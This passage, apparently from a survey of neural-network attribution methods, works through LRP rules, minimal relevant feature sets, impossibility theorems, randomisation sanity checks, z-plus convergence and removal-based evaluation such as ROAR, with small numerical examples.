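Gibaru and Nyiri also proved that the basic rule's map can jump when a ReLU switches on, while the z-plus map stays continuous under mild conditions. In the example, the basic rule's map has the same jump as gradient times input where x₁ equals x₂. Between (1.99, 2) and (2.01, 2), the z-plus map moves from (1.98, 1.99) to (2.02, 2.00). On VGG-16, very slight noise changed the basic rule's maps by 1.5% and those of the other rules by at most 0.11%. Stability is an advantage of z-plus, but a stable map can still be wrong. Every rule's map can still jump when a different neuron becomes the largest in a max-pooling window.

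Their measurements also show that conservation guarantees little. On 200 photographs, the totals were correct to about one part in a million. But under the basic rule, biases absorbed 92% of the output on average, and the total was correct only because it included their share. Under the z-plus rule, the maps for the most likely and second most likely classes ranked the pixels almost identically, with a correlation of 1.00 on 50 photographs.

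Gibaru and Nyiri also propose a new rule, Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, which compares the flow with the reference connection by connection instead of by proportions at each neuron. This rule violates implementation invariance. In their example, multiplying one hidden unit by 9 and dividing its outgoing weight by 9 leaves the function unchanged but changes the relevance through that unit from 3.33 to 4.29. Under z-plus, the relevance stays at 4 after the same rescaling.

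### Sets of inputs that fix the output

Guaranteeing that the marked inputs determine the classifier's decision requires a definition of "determine". *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives one. A set S of features is δ-relevant if the decision stays the same with probability at least δ when the features in S keep their actual values and the others are filled in at random. The smallest δ-relevant set is a natural explanation because no smaller set would be enough.

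Suppose the example network's answer is "yes" when y is positive, and each input is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. At (1, 2) the answer is "yes".

| Features kept | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| None | 2/3 |
| x₂ = 2 | 2/3 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 |

Keeping x₁ guarantees the answer, while keeping x₂ is no better than keeping nothing. The z-plus map, (0.33, 0.67), wrongly ranks x₂ first. The basic rule happens to get this case right, ranking x₁ first.

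The result depends on how the missing features vary. If x₂ could be any whole number from 0 to 4, keeping x₁ = 1 would preserve the answer with a probability of only 0.6. As with Shapley values, we have to define "missing" before we can prove anything about the explanation.

Finding the smallest set is extremely hard in general. Macdonald and colleagues studied classifiers that take d bits and return 0 or 1, with the missing bits filled in by fair coin flips. They showed that, for any δ in [½, 1), deciding whether a relevant set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. PP covers problems such as deciding whether more than half of all possible inputs give the answer 1, which can require a count over exponentially many cases. NP^PP combines the two, since one has to search through the possible sets, and checking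 even one set exactly requires such a count.

Finding a set close to the smallest size is also hard. Returning all d features is always correct, and that set is at most d times larger than necessary. Macdonald and colleagues proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) for all classifiers, for any α between 0 and 1. With 10,000 features and α = 0.1, this factor is about 3,981, so the result rules out even a guarantee that would allow 3,981 features where one is enough.

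The proof uses satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. It constructs a classifier that outputs 1 if the formula is true or if every bit in a long extra list is 1. It replaces each variable in the formula with several copies, and the variable counts as true only if all its copies are 1. The explanation is for the classifier's output on the all-ones input.

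If some assignment satisfies the formula, a small set containing only the copies of the variables that should be true is enough. Each variable that should be false will almost certainly have a 0 among its random copies, which makes it false. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the output can be 1 only through the long list, so the explanation has to keep nearly all of that list. An algorithm that always found a set even roughly as small as the smallest one could tell these cases apart and so solve the satisfiability problem.

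ReLU networks of moderate size can compute such classifiers, so the result applies to neural networks. Macdonald and colleagues use it to justify heuristic methods, then propose one of their own.

The theorem justifies heuristic methods only weakly. It rules out a fast method that works for every network, so using a method without such a guarantee is reasonable. But the same argument would justify a program that marks random pixels. LRP runs in polynomial time, so unless P = NP, any fast way of reading a set of inputs off an LRP map must produce a far larger set than necessary for some networks. The theorem doesn't show whether trained image classifiers are among those networks. They could be much easier to explain than the networks in the proof, and LRP could still do badly on them.

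Testing one proposed set is much easier than finding the smallest. Each random filling either preserves the decision or doesn't, so the range in Hoeffding's inequality is 1 here, and 26,500 fillings are enough for the accuracy discussed earlier. At 5 ms each, this takes a little over two minutes. A user can take the top-ranked features from any map and estimate how often they preserve the decision when the other features are filled in the chosen way.

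### Logic-based explanations and Merlin-Arthur classifiers

Logic-based methods aim for certainty instead of a high probability. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) surveys two main kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation answers "why?" with a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. In the example with inputs from 0 to 2, x₁ = 1 is an abductive explanation. A contrastive explanation answers "why not?" with a set of features whose change could alter the prediction. In the same example, x₁ alone is enough, since setting it to 0 changes the prediction to "no".

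Marques-Silva objects that heuristic methods can give explanations that are consistent with opposite predictions, such as both approving and rejecting a loan. This is true of x₂ = 2, the input that the z-plus map ranks highest, because the answer is then "yes" if x₁ is 1 and "no" if x₁ is 0.

These methods translate the model into logical constraints and give them to an automated reasoner. Marques-Silva argues that researchers are too quick to give up on problems that are hard in theory, because modern reasoners routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. He reports that computing formal explanations for random forests was faster than running heuristic methods. Polynomial-time algorithms can compute formal explanations for decision trees and some other simple models.

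Formal approaches are harder to apply to neural networks, where *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes them as needing exponential time. Requiring the prediction to hold for every possible value of the other features can also make the sets very large, because most combinations of pixel values are noise and the prediction must hold even on images that will never occur. Marques-Silva lists restricting the allowed inputs and using probabilistic explanations as ways to make the sets smaller.

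Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues instead built a classifier, Arthur, that comes with a guarantee. Arthur receives only a small part of each input. One program, Merlin, selects a part to lead Arthur to the right class, while another, Morgana, selects a part to lead it to the wrong one. Arthur isn't told which program made the selection and may answer "don't know".

Morgana prevents Merlin and Arthur from cheating. Suppose the classes are "boat" and "island", and both kinds of photograph contain sea and sky. Without Morgana, Merlin could show Arthur sea for every boat and sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, but the selected parts would be useless as explanations. Morgana can fool Arthur by showing him the sky from a boat photograph, so Arthur has to stop trusting these signals and Merlin has to select parts that differ between the classes.

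Suppose Arthur and Morgana both play as well as possible, and let ε be the share of inputs on which Arthur fails, either with Merlin's selection or because Morgana fools him. Then Merlin's selections are guaranteed to determine the class completely on some subset containing at least a share 1 − ε of the data.

One of the paper's examples shows why the restriction to a subset matters. Class A contains six images, each of a different fish, and one image of six different fruits together. Class B contains six images, each showing one of those fruits, and one image of all six fish. If Merlin shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, Arthur fails on only two of the 14 images. But each individual fish appears once in each class, so seeing it doesn't help identify the class. The paper calls this asymmetric feature correlation and includes a version of the guarantee that accounts for it, but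 the correlation is hard to calculate for complex data.

The theory covers two classes, and the experiments used two small datasets. A bigger limitation for most users is that they can't apply the method to a network they already have and would need to train a new classifier this way. The guarantee also concerns how much the selected part reveals about the true class, which is a fact about the data. Arthur's decision is certainly based on the selected part, because Arthur receives no other input.

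### Does the impossibility theorem apply?

Users often look at a feature's score to guess what would happen if that feature changed a little, such as whether a higher income would help a loan application. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that such guesses can be no better than chance for a large group of methods whose maps add up.

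The group consists of methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus its average over a baseline, which may be a single reference input. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. They satisfy the theorem's requirements, but the resulting scores don't answer the user's question. Sarpong and Commey instead describe the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

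Two models with one input show why:

- Model A: ReLU(x)
- Model B: 3 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − 1)

Models A and B both give 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 2, but near x = 2, A rises as x increases and B falls. With zero as the reference, a complete method must give the only input a score of 2 in both models, so the score doesn't show which way the output would move. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general by keeping a model's behaviour near the input fixed and changing its behaviour farther away until the score takes any desired value. ReLU networks of reasonable size are flexible enough for this.

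The heuristic methods behave as follows at x = 2:

| Method | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| LRP, basic rule | 2 | −2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 3 |
| LRP, z-plus | 2 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT, either rule | 2 | 2 |

The theorem essentially applies to DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT is complete, and it is linear when the network processes each feature in a separate branch, which is enough for the theorem's construction. It does not strictly fit Bilodeau and colleagues' definition of a method, though, because they require a method to depend only on the model's function, and DeepLIFT's map also depends on how the network computes that function.

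A method can fail even if the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem doesn't formally cover z-plus, because z-plus scores add up to the output itself instead of to a change from a baseline, and because z-plus isn't linear. At (3, 2), it gives x₁ a score of 1 for x₁ − x₂ but a score of 3 for x₁ alone. The table shows that it still fails in the same way. The basic rule avoids the problem in this example because biases absorb part of its relevance, which leaves its scores incomplete. Guided backpropagation isn't complete either, but it still gets model B wrong because it blocks the negative signal.

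Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient always correctly measures sensitivity to sufficiently small changes, though it can mislead about larger ones.

A worst-case theorem does not show how often the failure occurs. For one simple family of models with a single input, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of a complete and linear score is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of several real datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing, both at predicting the effect of raising a feature and at finding features that the model ignores. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. They advise deciding on the exact question and then running the model many times on suitably changed inputs.

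*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, with a proof checked by computer in Lean. When two features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rely on either one. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change from model to model. It can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves some features unranked. This limit applies to every method, including exact Shapley values, but it is a problem for people who want to learn about a task from one trained model. Someone who only wants to explain that model can accept an unstable ranking.

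### The model and the data

A map can be right about the model and still mislead people about the world. Haufe and colleagues made this point with linear models in brain imaging. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus noise, and a second sensor records only the noise. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract:

y = x₁ − x₂

When the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, the sensors read 3 and 2, and the output is 1. Gradient times input gives (3, −2). A doctor might conclude that activity at the second sensor is evidence against the condition, although that sensor contains no information about the signal.

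The usual reply is that a map describes the model, not the data. The model does use the second sensor, and its output would change if that reading changed, so (3, −2) is a correct description. The z-plus map, (1, 0), would suit the doctor better but leaves out the model's use of the second sensor. The reply is sound if people read maps only as descriptions of the model. In medicine and science, however, they often want to learn about the disease, which requires further assumptions about how the data arose. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers rarely state the assumptions needed to interpret an attribution as a causal effect, and that these assumptions hold even more rarely.

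Relying on a map, even just to describe a model, requires some trust in whoever built the model, because people can design or alter a network so that its maps mislead while its predictions hardly change.

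## Testing whether the map depends on the trained model

A map that explains what a network has learned should change when the trained weights are replaced with random ones. The randomisation test makes this replacement and computes the map again. If the two maps look alike, the learned weights had little influence on the original map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test and reported that guided backpropagation failed it.

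### The procedure

The main version, cascading randomisation, works from the top of the network down:

1. Compute the map for one image and one class with the trained network.
2. Replace the last layer's weights with random ones, like those of a network before training.
3. Compute the map again for the same image and class, and measure how similar the two maps are.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights are left.

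Another version randomises a single layer and leaves the rest trained, to isolate that layer's influence. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

The usual similarity measures are rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels when ranked by value, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in small windows. Both are 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

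The result can depend on whether the maps keep their signs. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised an image classifier's weights, a bird's outline stayed visible in the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients, and the rank correlation with the original maps stayed high for absolute scores. For signed scores, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, so bright pixels tend to get large positive or negative scores even if the gradient is noise.

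The example network shows how a map can survive. Suppose the random weights 0.6, −0.9 and −0.2 replace the output weights 1, 1 and −2. At (1, 2) the hidden units still give 3, 0 and 1, and the output becomes 1.6. The last two columns divide each map by its largest absolute score, as heatmap software often does:

| Method | Trained | Random top layer | Trained, rescaled | Random, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
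| Gradient | (3, −1) | (0.8, 0.4) | (1, −0.33) | (1, 0.5) |
| LRP, basic rule | (3, −2) | (0.8, 0.8) | (1, −0.67) | (1, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.6) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| LRP, z-plus | (0.33, 0.67) | (0.53, 1.07) | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) |

Guided backpropagation and z-plus ignore h₃ when its outgoing weight is negative, so changing that weight from −2 to −0.2 does not affect their rescaled maps. If the new weights belonged to the logit of a second class, both methods would give the same explanation for the two classes, a fault known as class insensitivity.

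Other random weights could have changed all four maps, for instance by making the weight of h₁ negative. The choice of random weights matters less in wide layers, but it is still a reason to repeat the test. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which presents a tool for explaining weather models, uses five sets of random weights. It also compares each map with the input, which helps to detect methods that mostly copy the input.

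### The 2018 result and the bug

Adebayo and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier and several smaller networks. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not change, no matter how much of the network was random. For a network that estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray, the guided map was almost indistinguishable from that of a network with entirely random weights.

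They also ran an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network. Its pictures looked much like guided backpropagation maps. People easily take such outlines for an explanation because they expect the evidence to be at the edges of the main object.

The guided backpropagation result was partly wrong. Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) could not reproduce it in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*. On two ResNet classifiers, their guided maps looked very different for random and trained weights. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even when the early layers were random. The bug may also have affected the X-ray comparison.

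Guided backpropagation still fails without the bug, but only when the later layers are randomised. Sixt and colleagues found that its map stayed the same when they randomised the last layer of VGG-16. Nie and colleagues had already seen this pattern in 2018, when they loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left the rest random. Each trained stage of convolutional layers removed more of the background from the guided map. Loading trained weights into the fully connected layers as well made almost no difference, although those layers determine the network's final choice between classes.

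### Why guided backpropagation recovers the image

Nie and colleagues proved that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input in a network with one layer of random convolutional filters, a ReLU and random output weights. The approximation improves with the number of filters and is the same for every class.

A filter's unit is active on an image patch only if the filter's weighted sum over the patch is positive, so an active filter points at least slightly in the patch's direction. Averaging many active filters cancels their components in other directions and leaves the patch. Guided backpropagation adds up the active filters with positive multipliers only, so its sum approaches the patch. If all the weights come from a standard normal distribution and the patch has length 1, each filter adds 0.16 times the patch on average.

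The gradient's multipliers are negative as often as positive, so the average is zero and the map is noise. Deconvolution without max-pooling also gives noise, because it includes the inactive filters, which point away from the patch and cancel the active ones. Max-pooling switches mostly select active units, so deconvolution with max-pooling recovers the image.

Small filters make the recovery easier. For filters with 27 weights (3 by 3 pixels in three colours), Nie and colleagues estimate that roughly a thousand filters are enough for an error below 0.1. A fully connected layer needs far more units because each one covers the whole image. Even 70,000 units gave a worse picture of a 64 by 64 image than 64 convolutional filters did.

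The proof does not cover trained networks. Nie and colleagues argue that trained early filters respond to edges, so patches without edges disappear from the map. They also argue that all the units in the first fully connected layer send back nearly the same picture, so all mixtures of these pictures with positive weights look alike. Their evidence for this last step comes from the weights of two units in VGG-16, but it fits their finding that guided backpropagation and deconvolution maps barely depend on the class, on average over 10,000 images. In another test, a tiny change to a photograph of a panda made the network classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation and deconvolution maps hardly changed.

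### Why z-plus maps converge

Z-plus maps ignore the later layers for a different reason. The z-plus rule passes relevance down one layer by multiplying it by a matrix with no negative entries. Each column of the matrix sums to 1 because it lists the shares into which one unit's relevance is split.

Take a network whose layers have two units each, and suppose that every layer has the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.7). One class starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and another class starts with all of it on the second:

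| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.600, 0.400) | (0.300, 0.700) |
| 2 | (0.480, 0.520) | (0.390, 0.610) |
| 3 | (0.444, 0.556) | (0.417, 0.583) |
| 5 | (0.430, 0.570) | (0.428, 0.572) |

The difference between the classes shrinks to 30% of its size at each layer. After five layers it is about 0.002, too small to see in a heatmap.

Sixt and colleagues proved more generally that a product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1 as the number of matrices grows, so that every column becomes a multiple of the same vector. Any starting relevance then leads to the same map apart from its scale and possibly its sign, and rescaling the heatmap removes the difference in scale. Geometrically, the columns of the first matrix span a cone. Each further matrix mixes these columns using non-negative weights, so the new columns stay inside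 the cone and span a narrower one.

The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. It describes an infinite product, so it does not establish how far the product has converged in a real network with 16 or 50 layers. Sixt and colleagues found in simulations that the product converges exponentially fast. Convolutional layers slow convergence because each one mixes only nearby positions.

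Negative entries can prevent convergence. The matrix with rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5) also conserves relevance, but after five layers (1, 0) becomes (16.5, −15.5) and (0, 1) becomes (−15.5, 16.5). The classes stay distinct, but the growth in magnitude can also amplify noise.

### How far real networks converge

Sixt and colleagues measured convergence on 200 validation images, using VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on the small CIFAR-10 photographs. They ran the cascading test and compared the maps for the correct class and a random class. In a third test, they started the backward pass from two random relevance vectors and tracked the angle between them from layer to layer. If a method converges, the cosine of that angle approaches 1.

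For the converging methods, the maps for the correct class and a random class were almost identical, with an SSIM very close to 1, while the other methods had an SSIM between 0.4 and 0.8. The cascading test split the methods into the same two groups.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| LRP, z-plus | Converges, among the fastest |
| LRP, alpha-beta with α = 2 | Converges |
| LRP, alpha-beta with α = 5 | Converges less on VGG-16, but the maps are noisy |
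| Deconvolution, guided backpropagation | Converge |
| LRP, basic rule | Does not converge |
| DeepLIFT | Does not converge |

Even in the six-layer network, the median cosine for z-plus was above 0.999999. The basic rule does not converge this way because it equals gradient times input, which keeps negative signals. The version of DeepLIFT that Sixt and colleagues analysed tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets one turn into the other at negative weights. When they removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too.

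Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because the standard test photographs usually contain one kind of object, so a map that marks the object looks right for any class. They also accept that the problem may do little harm in some uses. For example, a z-plus map of a brain scan could still mark signs of Alzheimer's disease if local patterns are enough to detect it and nothing else in the image points to another diagnosis.

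### Composite and contrastive LRP

Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommend using the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, which restores some of the lost information. In VGG-16, the maps from this composite method change when the top layers are randomized, but Sixt and colleagues found that mostly whole regions get stronger or weaker. Convergence begins again where the alpha-beta rule starts, so the top layers can influence which regions stand out but not the details within them. In ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the composite rules did not solve the problem.

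Contrastive LRP subtracts one map from another. Gu, Yang and Tresp introduced it in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018). If R is the map for the chosen class and R′ is the map for its opposite, such as all the other classes together, the result is

max(0, R − R′)

In the matrix example, subtracting the second class's map from the first gives (0.002, −0.002) after five layers, and removing negative values leaves (0.002, 0). Rescaling this for display gives (1, 0), so the heatmap looks decisive even though the original maps differed by only a fraction of a percent. Subtraction can therefore make class differences visible, but as Sixt and colleagues point out, it leaves the convergence unchanged. They also reject Gu, Yang and Tresp's explanation that class insensitivity comes from missing ReLU masks and pooling switches.

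*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives a small example in which one variant of contrastive LRP marks the wrong input. The variant starts with the chosen class's logit z and assigns −z/(N − 1) to each of the other N − 1 classes, regardless of their own logits. In the example, these penalties cancel the relevance of a hidden unit that mattered.

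### Objections to the test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to develop LRP, defend the methods that fail randomization tests. They start from conflicting evidence, since guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly when the weights are random but clearly beat the gradient in removal tests.

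One of their explanations is that the test favors noisy maps. Two maps whose pixels are unrelated have an SSIM close to zero, so a method that returned random noise would get the best possible score. Suppose a method doesn't use the network and returns the same picture every time, plus fresh noise with nine times the picture's variance. The part of SSIM that compares patterns would be about 0.1, and the method would seem to depend strongly on the weights. Gradient maps are noisy in deep networks, which may partly explain why they do well on the test.

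Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should partly survive when the top layers of a network are randomised, because much of the network stays intact. If the trained lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no set of weights in the top layers can make that pixel affect the output. When they randomised the upper layers of VGG-16, its LRP maps still left out grass and the surface of a lake. ResNets also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. Randomising one layer of a ResNet-34 changed its logits only moderately, so a similar map was correct.

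Large activations also tend to stay influential when the weights are random. Suppose two groups of the same size feed into a unit with random weights, and one group is at least ten times as active as the other. Binder and colleagues proved that the less active group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by their SSIM, and Binder and colleagues advise using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect. But these reasons don't explain the similarity between maps for different classes. Sixt and colleagues compared maps for two classes in a fully trained network, with the same skip connections for both. Some similarity is reasonable, since an empty sky may be irrelevant to every class, but an SSIM close to 1 means that the map hardly depends on the class it is supposed to explain.

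Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the similarity between maps from trained and random networks to the choice of task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network and a trained one may both respond to it, and correct maps for the two networks would then look alike.

Some tests used tasks in which the trained network had to ignore part of the picture. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The guided backpropagation map from the trained network marked only the espresso, while the map from a random network marked both. Guided backpropagation also passed a test using digits with extra shapes and another in which the network had to detect missing halves.

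The evidence consists of example pictures without similarity scores, but it fits what Nie and colleagues found. Training on these tasks can change the convolutional layers, which guided backpropagation depends on. Guided backpropagation passes the test when the comparison is with a different network, but this doesn't show that it can separate the evidence for "espresso" from the evidence for "baboon" in a network that recognises both.

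### Repaired versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two changes, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) presents as Smooth MPRT and Efficient MPRT. (MPRT stands for "model parameter randomisation test".) Smooth MPRT uses repeated sampling to reduce the influence of noise. Efficient MPRT avoids measuring similarity altogether and asks how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is random. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which applies the test to satellite images, gives the score as

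(complexity with random weights − complexity with trained weights) / complexity with trained weights

Entropy, a common measure of complexity, is low when a few pixels hold most of the relevance and highest when all pixels have equal shares. Suppose a map of four pixels has shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and randomising the network changes every share to 0.25. The entropy rises from 0.94 to 1.39, and the score is 0.47.

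The test needs only two maps per image instead of one for each stage of randomisation. *REPEAT* (2024) uses it because the original test takes too much computation. But complexity doesn't depend on where the relevance falls in the image. If randomisation moved the share of 0.7 from the first pixel to the last, the map would highlight a different pixel and the score would still be zero. Guided backpropagation might even pass, since its map shows the whole image for a random network but mainly the edges for a trained one.

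### The alignment account

Nie and colleagues' theorem covers guided backpropagation and deconvolution, and the rank-1 theorem covers rules with non-negative matrices. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer a single explanation for both guided backpropagation and z-plus. They measure how closely a map resembles the input by the cosine of the angle between the two, which they call alignment.

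In their account, both methods start from the ordinary gradient and delete terms that would reduce the map's alignment with the activations. In the example network at (1, 2), the gradient (3, −1) has an alignment of 0.14 with the input. Guided backpropagation deletes the signal through h₃ and produces the map (1, 1), which has an alignment of 0.95. The z-plus map, (0.33, 0.67), is exactly the input divided by 3.

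Zheng and colleagues proved that such methods recover the input in a network with one wide hidden layer, provided that the random weights are equally likely to point in any direction. This is more general than Nie and colleagues' result, which assumes normally distributed weights. A further theorem shows, under stricter conditions, that a signal already aligned with a layer's activations produces a better-aligned map in the layer below. Alignment can therefore increase from layer to layer on the way down to the input, even when the weights at the top are random.

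Zheng and colleagues tested the account by deleting most of the weights in the top layers of VGG-16 instead of randomising them. The maps lost much of their content, as they had predicted. They count this against the rank-1 explanation, which they take to imply that no change at the top matters. The experiment is weaker evidence than they suggest, because deleting so many weights can create columns of zeros or columns at right angles to each other, which the rank-1 theorem explicitly excludes.

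Their other experiment better challenges Binder and colleagues' claim about large activations. They started the backward pass from either the most active 10% of a layer's units or the least active 10% of those that were on. In the upper layers, both gave nearly the same map, so large activations cannot be the main reason the maps survive.

The theorems of Zheng and colleagues support the claim that these maps show which parts of the input activated units in the network. They go further and conclude that the maps show the input information the network uses for its decision, but an active unit may have no effect on the decision. For example, when the earlier network is given an added input x₃ whose two contributions always cancel, guided backpropagation gives the map (1, 1, 97), although x₃ never affects the output.

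### What a pass or a failure licenses

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. Passing it proves very little, because a program that used the network's weights to seed a random-number generator and returned the noise would pass at every layer. A pass therefore only justifies further tests of whether the marked pixels matter.

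A failure is more informative than a pass, but only about the layers that the user randomised. Before blaming the method, the user should check that the network's output changed, that the maps kept their signs, and that the image contains something a trained network should ignore. If the maps still match, they cannot support claims about what the randomised layers do. When those are the last layers, the map cannot explain why the network chose one class over another or help find a fault in those layers. It may still help to show which parts of an image the early layers pass on.

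The most useful check for questions about a particular class is to compare the trained network's maps for its two most likely classes, before any rescaling or subtraction. This check needs no random weights. If the maps are nearly identical while the network clearly prefers one class, they do not explain that preference.

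## Testing whether the map marks what the model uses

Random noise can pass the randomisation test, so a pass is only weak evidence that the marked pixels matter. The direct test is to change those pixels and measure how the output changes. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended this removal test to colour photographs from a version that Bach and colleagues had used for black-and-white images.

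The measure was meant to avoid relying on human judgement. When a network recognises a handwritten 3, a map that marks the whole digit looks sensible but doesn't explain why the network chose 3 rather than 8. Part of the evidence is the blank space on the left, where an 8 would have strokes.

### Removing the top-ranked inputs

The removal test has four steps:

1. Compute the map for an image and rank the pixels, or small regions, from the highest score to the lowest.
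2. Replace the top-ranked region with something uninformative, such as random colours, and record the network's score for the original class.
3. Replace the next region as well, and continue down the ranking.
4. Average the drop in the score over all the steps, and then over many images.

A larger average drop means a better ranking. In the example network at (1, 2), setting x₁ to zero lowers y by 3, setting x₂ to zero raises it by 1, and setting both to zero lowers it by 1, to 0. Removing x₁ first therefore gives total drops of 3 and 1 after the two steps, which average 2. Removing x₂ first gives −1 and 1, which average 0.

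| Method | Map | Removed first | Average drop | Sign of x₂ correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −1) | x₁ | 2 | Yes |
| Gradient times input, LRP's basic rule, DeepLIFT's Rescale | (3, −2) | x₁ | 2 | Yes |
| DeepLIFT's RevealCancel | (2.5, −1.5) | x₁ | 2 | Yes |
| Deconvolution | (2, 0) | x₁ | 2 | No |
| LRP, gamma rule with γ = 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | x₁ | 2 | No |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | Tie | 1, with ties broken at random | No |
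| LRP, z-plus | (0.33, 0.67) | x₂ | 0 | No |

The test uses only the ranking, so the gamma rule gets the top score even though it counts x₂ as evidence for the output. Comparing each input's score with the effect of removing that input alone would reveal the error. The gradient matches these effects exactly only by coincidence, because the slope for x₂ changes as x₂ moves to zero.

Samek and colleagues compared LRP with the gradient and deconvolution on three large photograph collections, and LRP did best. Several of them had helped to develop LRP, but they took its settings from the original paper without tuning them, which makes the result more convincing. The gradient was at a disadvantage because they used only its size, so a pixel that counts against the class could still get a high value, and removing such a pixel can raise the score.

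### Unfamiliar images and retraining

Removing pixels also creates off-distribution inputs. The score may fall because those pixels held important evidence, or because the network was never trained on images with grey patches.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, so most of the original fall came from the images being unlike those the network was trained on.

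They therefore proposed a test that includes retraining, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". ROAR first computes a map for every training and test image. It then sets the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image to the average colour and trains new networks on the altered images. The better the ranking, the further the new networks' accuracy should fall.

Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset, in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, to show why retraining helps. They removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone.

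On real photographs, the standard methods (guided backpropagation, the gradient and integrated gradients) all did worse than a random ranking, on all three datasets and at every level of removal. They were also no better than an edge detector.

The sign of the scores was part of the problem, since squaring them lifted all three methods slightly above random. Squaring can't change a ranking by absolute size, so the original rankings must have put pixels with large negative scores last. Computing maps for 15 noisy copies of each image and taking the average of their squares, or their variance, improved the results much more. On Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs, guided backpropagation with these steps gave the best results. Guided backpropagation can therefore be worse than random or the best in the comparison, depending on how the user processes its scores.

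The benchmark covered 18 versions of the methods and trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, for a total of 2,700 training runs. That takes a lot of computation, and later studies have often used the small images of CIFAR-10 instead. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that when DeepSHAP, guided backpropagation or integrated gradients chose which pixels to remove, accuracy did not fall until 70% of them were gone. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), integrated gradients also did poorly, despite satisfying axioms such as completeness.

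### What retraining measures instead

ROAR avoids one problem but creates another, because it measures the accuracy of a retrained network, while the map explains the original. Suppose a classifier recognises horses only by a photographer's watermark, so a correct map marks the watermark. When the watermark is removed from every image, the retrained network learns to recognise the horses themselves. Accuracy stays high, so the correct map fails the test.

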